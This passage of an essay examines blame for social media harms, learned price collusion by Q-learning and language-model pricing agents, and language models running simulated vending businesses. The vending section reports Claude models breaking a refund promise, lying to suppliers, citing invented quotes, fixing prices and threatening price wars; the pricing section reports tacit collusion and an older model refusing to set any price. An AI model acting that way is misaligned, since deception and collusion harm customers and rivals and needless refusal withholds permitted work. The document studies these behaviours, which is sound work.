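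About $12 billion of the money is guaranteed. Roughly another $5 billion depends on TikTok, YouTube and Snap accepting similar duties, in which case Meta's default limit also falls to one hour. Meta competes with these companies for attention, so if it alone cuts teenagers off at midnight, some of them will open TikTok. It therefore has a commercial reason to want the same rule for everyone. Meta can also easily afford the payments. It had just reported a quarterly profit of around $16 billion, and at that rate the full $17 billion, spread evenly over ten years, would take about ten days' profit a year.

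Settlements also ended the next Los Angeles trial. Meta settled with the last of its two teenage plaintiffs on 30 October and Snap settled with both on 2 November, two days before opening statements. Jones (2026), in *Snap settles with two teens during trial*, reports that the plaintiffs' lawyers expect the next test trials in March 2027.

School districts suing for the cost of dealing with pupils' problems have had mixed results. The first district chosen for trial settled with all the companies. Curley (2026) reported on 9 November in *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits* that a California appeals court had declined to revive four other districts' negligence and nuisance claims. Three days later, lawyers in the federal litigation were still arguing over witnesses for another district's coming trial, according to Atkins (2026) in *TikTok Backs School District In MDL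 Trial Witness Fight*.

European regulators can act before a user is injured. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, the largest platforms must assess the risks their services create and take reasonable steps to reduce them. In 2024 the European Commission began investigating whether Facebook and Instagram encourage addictive behaviour in children. In February 2026 it reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's design broke the Act, naming infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and personalised recommendations. The company can answer these accusations before the Commission makes a final finding, which can bring a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. The Commission does not have to prove that the design made any particular child ill, which was the most contested question in Los Angeles.

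### Fault without intending harm

The plaintiffs in these cases did not have to prove that an engineer wanted children to suffer. The law firm Armstrong Teasdale (2026) describes the Los Angeles case as an application of the centuries-old duty to act reasonably. Under that duty, a driver who hits someone while reading a message is at fault because he could have watched the road, even though he meant no harm.

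The relation between a company and a harm can take four forms:

| Harm | Invented example | The company's fault |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | Managers keep teenagers awake because tired ones buy more | It uses the harm to get what it wants |
| Foreseen | Researchers report that autoplay costs teenagers sleep, and managers keep it for the extra viewing | It knows, and goes ahead |
| Foreseeable | Nobody checks, though a short test would have revealed the lost sleep | It fails to find out |
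| Unforeseeable | Autoplay triggers an illness that medicine has never described | None |

Negligence can cover both foreseen and foreseeable harms, but foreseeing a harm isn't always enough to make a company negligent. A car maker knows that some of its customers will die on the road, but it is negligent only if it leaves out a precaution that reasonable care requires.

The Los Angeles form combined "knew" and "should have known" in one question, so the answers don't show whether jurors thought Meta had foreseen the harm or merely should have. In *Verdict Form — Compensatory Damages and Claim of Punitive Conduct*, the jurors also found by clear and convincing evidence, a stricter standard than for ordinary negligence, that both companies had acted with malice, oppression or fraud. Under California's Civil Code, malice can mean either an intent to hurt someone or despicable conduct in conscious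 disregard of other people's safety. Managers can disregard a danger in this way even if all they want is more viewing time.

A New York ruling shows a limit to platforms' liability. In May 2022, 18-year-old Payton Gendron murdered ten Black people at a supermarket in Buffalo after absorbing racist conspiracy theories online. Survivors and relatives sued the platforms for helping to radicalise him. On 23 November 2026 the state's highest court dismissed their claims by four votes to three. According to The Straits Times' *Social media companies not liable for Buffalo mass shooting*, the majority called his actions "so extraordinary as to sever the causal chain". WXXI News' *Appeals court upholds dismissal of social media claims* (2026) adds that the majority did not decide whether Section 230 protected Meta, YouTube and the other large platforms.

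Whether the murders were foreseeable depends on how one describes them. No engineer could have predicted that Gendron would attack that shop. But Judge Jenny Rivera, dissenting, thought a jury should decide whether mass shootings had become common enough to put the companies on notice, which is a question about the risk across all their users. The majority still has a point that any link between the feed and the deaths was indirect. Gendron could judge murder to be wrong and chose to commit it, whereas K.G.M. complained of what the platforms had done to her directly.

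Judge Caitlin Halligan, who concurred, relied on that distinction and suggested that users harmed directly by addictive design might have a claim. John Elmore, a lawyer for several of the Buffalo families, objected that Gendron could then sue over his own addiction while the people he shot could not. That would be hard to explain to the families, but Gendron would still have to prove what the design did to him, and a judge could refuse to compensate him for the results of his own crime.

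### Learned Hand's arithmetic

How much care is reasonable? In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed a formula while deciding who should pay for a barge that had broken loose and sunk in New York harbour while the man in charge of it was ashore. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

$$B < P \times L$$

where $B$ is the burden of the precaution, $P$ the probability of harm without it and $L$ the size of the loss.

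Suppose a platform has 10 million users under 18, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of suffering harm worth $50,000 because autoplay runs all night. A safeguard that turns it off would cost $10 million. About a thousand minors will be harmed, so the expected loss is

$$10{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} \times \$50{,}000 = \$50 \text{ million}$$

Under Hand's test, the company should pay for the safeguard, at least if it works. The company should compare the safeguard's cost with the harm it would prevent, which may be only part of the total. If the safeguard prevented half the harm, it would save $25 million and still be worth buying, but if it prevented only a tenth, it would save $5 million and leaving it out would not be negligent. The company therefore needs to test how well a precaution works.

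A company that maximises profit, by contrast, counts only the harm it has to pay for. If one in ten of the thousand injured minors sues and wins, the company expects to pay $5 million in compensation, so it saves money by leaving autoplay on. If juries double every award with punitive damages, as the Los Angeles jury did, the total rises to $10 million. That only equals the cost of the safeguard, even if the safeguard works perfectly. In this example, the awards would have to be ten times the compensation for the company to bear the whole cost of the harm.

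Hand's formula makes duties grow with the number of people a system affects. Each minor in the example faces an expected loss of $5, so a perfectly effective $10 million safeguard becomes a duty once the platform has more than 2 million minors. A larger audience can therefore increase what a feed's designers owe, although it doesn't make the feed any more of a moral agent.

The formula also requires someone to put a price on a child's suicidal thoughts, and it treats a thousand children who each lose $50,000 the same as 50 million people who each lose a dollar. It ignores the fact that users bear the harm while the company gets the savings, which matters more when those users are too young to agree to the risk. $B$ should include the lost pleasure of people who like autoplay, even though the company doesn't pay for it. The formula leaves out some wrongs entirely. Lying to parents is wrong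 even when it does no measurable damage, and on Graff's view a platform can wrong people by putting their plans at risk even if none of them becomes ill.

### The dispute over causes

Critics of the verdict can point to scientific doubt. In 2023 a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded that the research did not show that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level. Many studies find that unhappy teenagers use their phones more, but unhappiness may be the cause of the phone use. Experiments avoid that problem. In one of the best known, the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid American adults to leave Facebook for four weeks in 2018 and found that their well-being improved slightly, by about 0.09 standard deviations. But the subjects were not children, and four weeks is much shorter than a childhood spent using Instagram.

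A small average effect is compatible with grave harm to a few people. If one user in 10,000 declines by two standard deviations and nobody else changes, the average falls by 0.0002 standard deviations, which no survey could detect. Defenders of the platforms should therefore not treat a null result as proof of safety. But surveys can't confirm such a harm either, so jurors must rely on the patient's testimony, her records and expert opinion, all of which are easier to get wrong. The Race to the Bottom's *K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms, Inc* predicts that the companies will argue on appeal that the link between the features and her illness was too weak to support the verdict.

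Jurors had to find that the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in her harm, which is easier to establish than that the apps made her ill. They could find this while believing that her childhood was also a substantial factor. The rule is sensible for illnesses with several causes, but a finding under it doesn't show how she would have fared without the apps.

Doubt about causes also affects the duty to take care less than it affects compensation, so a company can have a duty to guard against a danger before anyone could win damages for it. Suppose managers think it only 50% likely that all-night autoplay harms anyone as the example assumes. The expected harm is then $25 million, and a $10 million safeguard that would prevent most of it is still worth buying. A jury that thought it 50% likely that autoplay had injured a user should award her nothing, because a plaintiff has to show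 that her claim is more likely true than not.

### Design and speech

Newspapers choose what goes on the front page, and American courts protect that choice. Meta says its choices about organising other people's posts deserve the same protection. Kuhl answered that features such as endless scroll are unlike a publisher's selection, because they affect how people use the platform whatever content they see.

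The distinction between design and content is clearest when a feature does harm without any help from the content. Some Victorian publishers bound books in cloth coloured green with arsenic. People handled these books because of the words inside, but a publisher whose binding poisoned a reader could hardly use freedom of speech as a defence. Infinite scroll is a harder case because it works only if the posts are interesting. Still, the company can end the feed at some point without removing any posts or choosing between opinions, so it is reasonable to treat the scroll as design.

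Ranking is an even harder case, because a rule that puts quarrels below messages from friends changes what people read, and a court that ordered such a rule would be shaping public debate. Tess Vartanian of the Center for Democracy & Technology, which supported the platforms in the Buffalo case, argued in a statement to BTPM News, carried by WXXI News, that Section 230 and the First Amendment protect ranking decisions and that liability could encourage censorship. This worry is serious, because a company that might have to pay for every controversial post could rank all such posts so low that few people would see them.

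But a program that orders posts by predicted engagement expresses little opinion about them. A federal judge in California took roughly that position when ruling on a state law against giving children algorithmic feeds without parental consent. According to Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law*, the judge told the companies that predictive algorithms showing "interesting" content are not protected speech. If higher courts agree, legislators could restrict what a feed optimises without telling platforms which opinions to promote. If they side with Biedscheid, regulators will mostly be left with time limits, notifications and warnings.

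### Smaller services

Rules written with Meta in mind may be too expensive for a small forum. Suppose a forum has 100,000 users under 18 who face the same risk as before. It can expect ten injuries, costing $500,000 in total. Hand's test would not require it to spend $10 million on a safeguard, but would require it to switch autoplay off at midnight if that cost $50,000. The test therefore burdens small services less than a uniform rule would.

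Lawsuits and compliance are harder on small companies. A seven-week trial could bankrupt a small company that would have won it. Age checks and outside audits also have fixed costs, which a company with a billion users can bear most easily. The law professor James Grimmelmann told Bansal and Hendrix that Meta was trying to push the whole industry towards strict age verification. Legislators can reduce this problem by exempting small services from the most expensive duties, as the European Union does by reserving its strictest rules for very large platforms. The drawback is that a child on an exempt site can be hurt just as badly.

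### Who is to blame

The Los Angeles jurors did not have to decide whether Meta is a moral agent. The legal test for negligence is whether a designer acted as a reasonable designer would have, so someone who tries their best but has poor judgment can be liable without deserving much blame. The finding of malice, oppression or fraud is closer to moral condemnation, but it is compatible with both List's view that a company can itself be blameworthy and Velasquez's view that all the blame belongs to people inside it.

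When a company faces punitive damages for what an employee did, California's Civil Code requires that an officer, director or managing agent took part in the malice, authorised it or approved it afterwards. The jurors' form, however, named no individuals. It divided responsibility between the two companies but not among their thousands of employees.

Knowledge and control are the best guides to how much blame each person deserves. An engineer who built infinite scroll because every rival had it, and who never saw the research on teenagers, may deserve little. An executive who read the experts' objections to the beauty filters and approved them anyway had the information and the power to refuse. Employees who raised concerns deserve less blame than those who stayed quiet, though someone who warned her managers and then kept building the feature for years may still deserve some.

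The hardest managers to judge are those who never learned of the harm. The philosopher Gideon Rosen argues that people who do wrong out of ignorance are to blame only if their ignorance resulted from an earlier choice they knew was wrong. On this view, a manager who never thought of testing autoplay on teenagers might be blameless, even if a jury rightly calls the company negligent. That seems too generous to someone whose job was to think of it. But Rosen's standard would still allow us to blame a manager who cancelled a study because he was afraid of what it would find.

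Outsiders can rarely tell which kind of manager they are dealing with without internal documents and sworn testimony. The Straits Times' *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (2026) points out that settling before a trial keeps both out of public view. Mark Zuckerberg, Mosseri and Snap's chief executive, Evan Spiegel, had been expected to testify in the Los Angeles trial that the November settlement ended.

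## Pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices high

A pricing program can pursue profit directly, whereas a social media feed earns money indirectly by holding people's attention. The program sets a price, records how much the sales brought in and adjusts the next price, with profit as its only measure of success. Such programs are common. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) cites a study of more than 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon in which over a third of the vendors had automated their prices by 2015.

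If competing sellers all set prices with programs that learn from profit, prices may settle at a high level even though nobody agreed to keep them there. Customers would then lose money, as they do when sellers conspire to fix prices.

### Learning by trial and reward

Much of the research uses Q-learning, a method from 1989 of learning by trial and reward. The program keeps a table with a row for each situation it might face and a column for each price it might charge. Each cell holds an estimate of the total profit that will follow from charging that price in that situation, with later profit counting for less. In the simulations by Calvano and colleagues, a situation is the pair of prices that two sellers charged in the last period. With 15 possible prices, the table has 225 rows and 3,375 cells.

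After each period the program updates the cell it has just used:

$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}}(s,a) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{a'} Q_{\text{old}}(s',a')\right]$$

Here $s$ is the situation, $a$ the price charged, $\pi$ the profit just earned and $s'$ the next situation. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how much weight new experience gets, and the discount factor $\delta$ sets how much a pound next period is worth compared with a pound now.

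In an invented example, two sellers charge the same high price and each earns £32 a period. If $\delta$ is 0.95, continuing for ever is worth £640. One program's table values a price cut too highly, at £650, so the program tries one. It takes customers from its rival and earns £37 that period. But the rival then cuts its price too, and the best estimate for the new situation is only £610. The bracket is therefore 37 + 0.95 × 610, or £616.50. With a learning rate of 0.15, the estimate for cutting the price drops from £650 to about £645. After two more attempts with the same result, it is about £637, which is less than £640, so the program keeps its price high.

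The program also has to try prices that look bad to find out whether any are good. At first it picks prices at random, but it does so less often over time.

### Two sellers that never communicate

Calvano and colleagues put two of these programs into a simulated market and let them compete until their behaviour stopped changing. The programs had no information about demand and could not send each other messages, and nobody had told them to cooperate. They ended up charging prices well above the competitive level, which here means the prices at which neither seller could earn more in that period by changing only its own price.

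To measure how far above, the researchers used the average profit gain:

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{\pi} - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N}$$

where $\bar{\pi}$ is the average profit per seller, $\pi^N$ the profit under competition and $\pi^M$ the profit if a single monopolist set both prices. A value of 0 means competition and 1 means full monopoly. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, later reused this market with sales multiplied by a hundred. In their units a seller earns 22.29 a period under competition and 33.75 under monopoly. If each seller earns 32.03, the gain is

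$$\Delta = \frac{32.03 - 22.29}{33.75 - 22.29} \approx 0.85$$

which is the average that Calvano and colleagues found in their main experiment. With other learning settings it ranged from 0.70 to 0.90. It fell to 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four.

To find out why neither program undercut the other, the researchers forced one to cut its price for a single period and watched how the other responded. When both had been charging 1.78, with costs of 1, the other program cut its own price by about 13% in the next period, however large the first cut had been. In most cases prices returned to their old level within five to seven periods. The program that made the first cut lost 3–4% of its long-run profit on average, and cutting was unprofitable more than 95% of the time. Neither program resents being undercut, and economists call this retaliation "punishment" only because of its effect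 on profits.

Two further tests support this explanation. Programs that couldn't remember past prices, and so couldn't retaliate, earned little more than they would under competition. Programs that gave the future little weight also priced much more competitively, as the theory of repeated games predicts, with a gain of only 0.16 when $\delta$ was 0.35. If the high prices had come from a failure to learn, taking away memory or foresight shouldn't have lowered them so much.

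### From simulations to petrol stations

The programs learned very slowly. With settings in the middle of the range, they took 850,000 periods on average to settle, or about eight years if each period lasted five minutes.

In *Artificial Collusion*, den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel argue that Q-learning can reach collusive prices only on timescales irrelevant to the firm's own objective. This is a serious objection because, at a discount factor of 0.95 a period, a pound that arrives a hundred periods from now is worth less than a penny today, and profits that arrive after hundreds of thousands of periods are worth practically nothing. They also object that the simulations commit both competitors to the same algorithm. A real seller who lost money for years would buy a different program.

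Calvano and colleagues admit that speed is an open problem, but note that profits start to rise long before the programs settle. Firms could also train programs in a simulation before using them, but this training only partly carries over to new opponents. When the researchers re-paired trained programs, the profit gain fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, because each original pair had learned its own way of coordinating. The gain then recovered in less than a tenth of the original training time.

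The best-known evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations. In 2024, the economist Stephanie Assad and three colleagues published a study of what happened after pricing software became widely available there in 2017. German stations must report every price change to a public authority, so detailed price data exist. The researchers did not know which stations had bought the software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in behaviour, such as more frequent price changes and faster responses to rivals.

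After stations appeared to adopt the software, margins rose at those with competitors nearby but not at those without. In places with two stations, margins rose only if both had adopted it. Better estimates of what drivers would pay can't easily explain this pattern on their own, because stations with no competitor would have gained from them too.

But the study can't show how the margins rose. Nobody outside the companies knew which programs the stations used or whether those programs learned as the simulated ones did. Two stations that bought from the same supplier might also have coordinated through it. Another problem is that stations that adopted the software may differ from those that didn't. To reduce this problem, the researchers relied on decisions by the brands' headquarters, which are less likely to depend on conditions at any one station. The evidence suggests that pricing software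 can weaken competition, but not that it did so by learning to punish price cuts.

### Language models as price setters

Language models avoid the problem of slow learning. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) notes that these models are already trained on broad data and can work in many markets from plain written instructions. Fish and colleagues report that several airlines, including Delta, have adopted pricing tools based on generative AI.

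Fish and colleagues had two agents based on GPT-4 set prices for the sellers in the simulated market. They told each agent to make its user's long-run profit its top priority. They did not mention cooperation or retaliation, or reveal that the competitor was also a program. Each agent saw up to a hundred periods of past prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for itself. The agents were charging well above the competitive price within 300 periods, rather than hundreds of thousands.

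Small changes in the wording of the agent's instructions made a large difference to its profits. One version contained a repeated instruction not to undermine profitability, and another contained a reminder that a lower price usually sells more. Both produced high prices, but the first led to profits close to the monopoly level, while the second led to an average profit of 28.62, a gain of about 0.55. A shopkeeper could easily write either sentence without intending to fix prices.

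The agents may have kept prices high to avoid price wars. Of about 88,000 sentences in their notes, only 239 mentioned a price war, but 221 of those were about avoiding one. To test whether such sentences affected prices, the researchers returned to earlier points in the simulation and replaced an agent's plans with a warning against price wars. Prices rose by about 5% of the monopoly markup. Inserting a plan to undercut the competitor lowered them by about the same amount. This experiment is better evidence than the notes alone, because a model's account of its reasoning may have little to do with what it does.

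In February 2026 the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, using the wording that had produced the highest prices. The average profit was 27.19, a profit gain of 0.43, and the median run's profit was 29.19, a profit gain of 0.60. Both were lower than GPT-4's results with the same wording, but still well above the competitive level.

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested whether this would persist in a market where sellers differ. They used agents based on DeepSeek-R1, an open model, and varied one factor at a time.

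| Sellers | Average price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with less data on the competitor's past prices | 7% |
| One patient agent, one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| One larger and one smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

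The results are reassuring about markets with many sellers or very different programs. But many towns have only two or three supermarkets, and sellers may well choose the same few popular models. Mixing a larger and a smaller model did not keep prices down, because the smaller one followed the larger one's price. Keppo and colleagues think mismatched programs' failure to coordinate may also explain why margins at German stations rose only where all local competitors had adopted the software.

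The two studies disagree about whether agents' patience affects prices. Fish and colleagues told their agents that earlier profit was always better than later profit, and prices barely changed. But their instructions still asked for profit over many periods, whereas Keppo and colleagues gave each agent a specific time horizon. Keppo and colleagues also found that agents based on GPT-5-mini responded to instructions to avoid collusion.

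A language model differs from a Q-learning table in that it can at least discuss whether fixing prices is wrong. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT in 2024 whether it would lead a seller to collude, it replied that it wouldn't help, because collusion is considered illegal and unethical. The reply was not strictly false, since the agents in the experiment never made an agreement. But a shopkeeper who relied on it would be badly misled. List's test for moral agency requires that a judgement affect what the agent does, and here a correct opinion about cartels did nothing to bring prices down. (When models could communicate by other means, in a simulated vending business, they did use them to fix prices.)

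Fish and colleagues first tested several models as a seller with no competitors. In two of three runs, Claude 2.1, an older model, stopped after a few periods and refused to set a price, in one case on the grounds that its advice could manipulate prices or take advantage of consumers. Refusing to set any price is poor moral judgement, because a shop has to charge something, and it was also bad for business. The researchers chose GPT-4, the only model that reliably found the most profitable price, and a shopkeeper would probably have done the same. Sellers who choose programs by their profits will tend to reject the ones that hesitate, whether or not the hesitation was justified.

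### Why competition law may find no agreement

In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Charging a high price is not in itself an offence, and neither is matching the price at the petrol station across the road. To prove a conspiracy, a prosecutor normally needs evidence that the sellers reached some sort of understanding, such as messages between them or a meeting after which all their prices rose.

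Two pricing programs may leave no evidence of this kind. A prosecutor who obtained both of the Q-learning programs would find two tables of numbers. Calvano and colleagues say that the law has tolerated unspoken coordination partly because it is hard for people to achieve, a reason that may no longer hold if programs can do it easily. Another reason for tolerance still applies, which is that a court can't sensibly order a shop to ignore the prices next door in the way it can order competitors to stop meeting.

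Investigators can test a pricing program in a way they can't test a sales manager. An authority can demand a copy, place it in a simulated market and cut a competitor's price to see whether the program retaliates. Officials have also warned companies against blaming their software. Fish and colleagues report that in May 2026 Daniel Glad, a senior official in the US Justice Department's antitrust division, said that "'The model did it' is not compliance". It is fair to hold a company's internal controls to that standard, but doing so doesn't make two programs that act independently a conspiracy.

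The case against RealPage, which sells software that recommends rents, was easier because it involved a common program. In August 2024 the Justice Department and several states sued the company, alleging that competing landlords gave it confidential information about their leases and that its software used this information to recommend rents to all of them. On that account, the landlords did not need to contact each other to coordinate rents, because they had all knowingly joined a system that used their competitors' private data.

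RealPage denied wrongdoing and settled in November 2025 without paying a fine. Under the proposed terms, its software may not use competitors' confidential data to recommend rents, and RealPage may train its models on such data only once they are at least a year old. It must also redesign features that held rents up or aligned them, and accept a court-appointed monitor. Greystar, the largest American landlord, had separately agreed to pay $50 million to settle tenants' claims.

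Keppo and colleagues see their result on unequal data as support for the theory behind the case. The support is indirect, because their experiment withheld information about past prices from only one seller, whereas the settlement removes all sellers' access to private data. If every landlord can still see what the others advertise, coordination might survive.

Two states have also changed their laws. Since January 2026, California has banned using a "common pricing algorithm" as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and coercing anyone to adopt the price it recommends. The term covers any method used by two or more people that draws on competitors' data to influence prices. The law also makes it easier for plaintiffs to get a case past its first stage. New York's law, in force since December 2025, covers only housing. It forbids landlords to knowingly or recklessly set rents on the advice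 of software that gathers and analyses rental information from two or more landlords.

Neither law clearly covers the simulated markets, where each seller has its own program and sees only public prices. Two shops that consult the same language model about each other's prices might be using a common pricing algorithm as California defines it, but someone suing them would still have to show that they had an agreement or that somebody coerced them.

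### Is anyone responsible for the high prices?

Suppose two shopkeepers in a small town each buy a pricing program from a different supplier and tell it to earn as much as it can. Neither shopkeeper has heard of the research or wants to cheat anyone. A year later, prices in both shops are a fifth higher than they would be under competition, and a pensioner pays £60 for groceries that would have cost £50. The programs are intentional agents but not moral agents, since they can't judge that overcharging her is wrong. If nobody else is to blame either, this looks like a responsibility gap.

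Andreas Matthias, who introduced the idea in 2004, argued from the unpredictability of machines that learn:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control its behaviour well enough.
2. A machine that learns changes its own rules while in use, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict or control what it will do.
3. Neither of them is therefore responsible for what it has learned to do.
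4. The machine can't be responsible either.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, quote his view that we can't do without such machines, because some tasks are too complicated for simpler programs.

The second step is the weak one, because a program's general behaviour can be predictable even when its exact prices are not. Nobody could have known what the grocery program would charge for milk on a given Tuesday, but since 2020 anyone who develops pricing software could have known that two programs of this type may learn to keep prices high. Training a pair of the simulated Q-learning programs takes a few seconds of computing time, so a supplier could run two copies against each other before selling one. A supplier who skipped that test now would have little excuse, though one who sold a similar program in 2015 would have had a much better one.

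Veluwenkamp and Hindriks make a similar point with the example of a drunk driver. He may be unable to steer properly when he crashes, but he is still to blame because he could have prevented the crash by not getting into the car. They call this indirect blame, and they think it can pass from one agent to another. If someone sabotages your car and you crash, the saboteur is to blame even though you were driving. Similarly, the people who designed, made or approved a program may be to blame for what it does.

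The shopkeepers have a better excuse than the suppliers, because most people who buy software can't test it against a rival's. They lose that excuse once they notice their margins have grown for no obvious reason and decide not to ask why.

Another reply is that this is the old problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a harm that none of them seems responsible for all of it. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that the responsibility gap attributed to AI is either this problem or the question of whether a group can be responsible as a body. Pricing fits the description well, because one program can't keep prices high alone. Each shopkeeper can truthfully say that his program would have done no harm if the other shop had kept its prices low. That alone doesn't clear him, just as it didn't clear the directors who voted unanimously against door lights. But sharing responsibility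 still requires knowledge, so two people who unknowingly combine to cause harm are innocent.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks go further and argue that responsibility gaps are impossible. They define a gap as a case where an artificial agent does something for which blame is fitting, but no human can be blamed. They argue that if blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone, and if there is a reason to do something, it must be possible to do it. So whenever blame is fitting, someone can be blamed, and no case can meet both conditions of the definition.

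The argument is valid, but it relies heavily on the word "fitting". List and Himmelreich define a gap without that word, by comparison with a human, and no contradiction follows from their definition. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reply that an adult human is the wrong comparison. A program that can't respond to moral reasons is more like a young child, and nobody thinks blame is missing when a toddler breaks a vase.

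Even if comparing the programs with humans is the right test, it is hard to apply to pricing. Two shopkeepers who watched each other's prices and never undercut each other, without communicating, would not normally break American price-fixing law. The programs may therefore leave no legal gap, because a person would have escaped liability too. The moral case is less clear. Many people would think somewhat badly of a grocer who knowingly kept prices a fifth too high for pensioners, but others would say he was only running a business. Whether the programs leave a moral gap depends on which view of the grocer is right.

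Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think the real fault is what they call a control gap. An agent has one if its causal control falls short of the moral control it should have or imitate. Moral control means being able to recognise moral reasons and act on them. The grocery programs strongly influence what people pay, but they have nothing equivalent to a decent grocer's conscience. A control gap exposes people to an unacceptable risk, so designers, manufacturers and regulators have a duty to close it before anyone is hurt.

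They list four ways to do this: giving the system moral agency, keeping meaningful human control over it, engineering it to be safe, and controlling it socially. For a pricing program, human control could mean having a person review sudden price rises, and safety engineering could mean testing the program against copies of itself and capping its margins. None of these measures requires the program to understand fairness. This makes the idea more useful than a search for missing blame, because it gives a supplier immediate, practical steps. But it doesn't establish how high a price has to be before the risk becomes unacceptable, which is most of what people disagree about in pricing.

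Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, accepts that responsibility gaps exist but denies that AI makes them a new or worse problem. Gogoshin thinks the ordinary practice of blame is already deeply flawed, and that we don't need it to protect what matters, such as responsible behaviour and fewer harms. That seems too dismissive of blame in general, since people who have been deliberately cheated reasonably want more than a refund. But the view fits the pensioner's case, since she probably cares more about getting her £10 back than about finding someone to resent.

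### Paying without fault

Strict liability could recover the overcharge for the customer. English law has long made the keeper of a tiger pay for the injuries it causes, however strong the cage was. A legislature could similarly require sellers to return any overcharge that their pricing programs produced, without proof that anyone had conspired or been careless. List suggests strict liability for cases of this kind. It is fair to make the seller return the extra profit, since the seller kept it. Sellers would also have a reason to demand programs that their suppliers had tested.

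An overcharge is harder to identify than a tiger bite, however. In a simulation, researchers can calculate the competitive price exactly because they wrote the formula for demand. In a real town, grocery prices may have gone up because of a bad harvest or higher rent. A court that mistook that increase for an overcharge would punish a shop for passing on its costs, and fear of such mistakes might lead shops to charge less than they need to stay open. Legislators could limit the damage by making sellers repay money only if there is evidence that their program retaliates against price cuts, which an investigator can test for.

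Refunds would also miss some of the people who lost out. In the market that Fish and colleagues simulated, the demand formula implies that the two sellers together sell about 94 units a period at the competitive price and about 73 at the monopoly price. The buyers of those 73 units could claim a refund, but the people who would have bought the other 21 at the competitive price could not, because they paid nothing.

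## Language models told to run a business for profit

A language model that runs a whole business can make money by lying to the customers, suppliers and competitors it writes to, whereas a program that only sets prices can overcharge people but can't lie to them. The model also writes out its reasoning as it works, and it sometimes writes that what it is about to do is wrong.

### A year with a vending machine

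Much of the evidence comes from Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests AI systems by giving them businesses to run. *Vending-Bench* (2025) describes the company's first test, a simulated vending machine business. In Vending-Bench 2, the test used for newer models, a model starts with $500 and runs the business for a simulated year. It can search the internet, send and read email, pay people, restock the machine, change prices and collect the money. Other AI models play the suppliers, according to Inc. Some suppliers are dishonest, some deliveries never arrive, and customers ask for refunds. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, a model's score is the money it has at the end of the year, averaged over five runs.

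Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026), a summary of one of Andon Labs' posts, reports that every model gets the same instructions, which are to "do whatever it takes to maximize your bank account balance" over the year and include no ethical guidelines. The score has no term for honesty, just as the feed's score had none for sleep. But engineers built the feed to maximise its score, whereas the language model receives its goal as a sentence and interprets it using everything it learned in training, including a great deal about honesty.

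In a competitive version called the Arena, several models run machines in the same place. They can email each other, trade stock, send money and report unfair behaviour to management. They know their competitors are AI agents but see only their human pseudonyms. In a talk recorded by AI Engineer (2026), Andon Labs said it aimed to create incentives for misconduct without forcing a model into it.

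### Profit and conduct in 2026

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, finished the solo test with an average of $8,018, beating the previous record of $5,478. Claude World describes how the model treated a customer called Bonnie, who complained about an expired Snickers bar. The model promised her a $3.50 refund, then reasoned that "every dollar counts" and never sent it. In its review of the year, it listed refund avoidance among its successful strategies and wrote that this had saved hundreds of dollars.

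It also told a supplier that it bought more than 500 units a month from that supplier alone, and got a 40% discount, although it was buying from others too. In other negotiations it cited made-up cheaper quotes. In the Arena it persuaded all three competitors to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3 for water. When one competitor ran out of stock, the model sold it goods at markups of 22% to 75%.

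Some of these acts are worse than others. Many honest wholesalers charge more when a buyer is desperate. Keeping Bonnie's $3.50 is harder to defend, because the model had told her she would get it.

Claude Opus 4.8 behaved better and earned less. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (May 2026) reports finding none of the deception or attempts to gain power over competitors seen in other recent Claude models. Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often. In one case it reasoned about whether it might be reported for collusion, then agreed to the deal and raised its main drink prices by about 34%. It also threatened competitors with a price war if they undercut the agreed price.

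Most of Opus 4.8's losses had causes other than its honesty. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 in one run for a worthless membership. It often left the machine nearly empty. It also paid suppliers about twice as much as Opus 4.7 did, the only one of these failings that lying might have reduced. Andon Labs found that the model did much better when it was set to reason less, perhaps because it had to compress its memory less often.

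Other results also suggest that cheating isn't what makes money here. In one Arena comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 refunded every customer who asked and still earned more than Opus 4.7, which refunded nobody. Even the best models earn less than a fifth of the $63,000 that Andon Labs thinks a strong human strategy could make. A model could therefore gain far more from better buying and stocking than from keeping Bonnie's refund.

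Claude Fable 5, released in June, again showed some of the earlier behaviour. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that it lied to a supplier about a competing offer and planned to make a competitor dependent on it for stock so that it could dictate that competitor's prices. In five Arena runs against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, Fable 5 finished behind both and was the only model to propose fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted its proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did.

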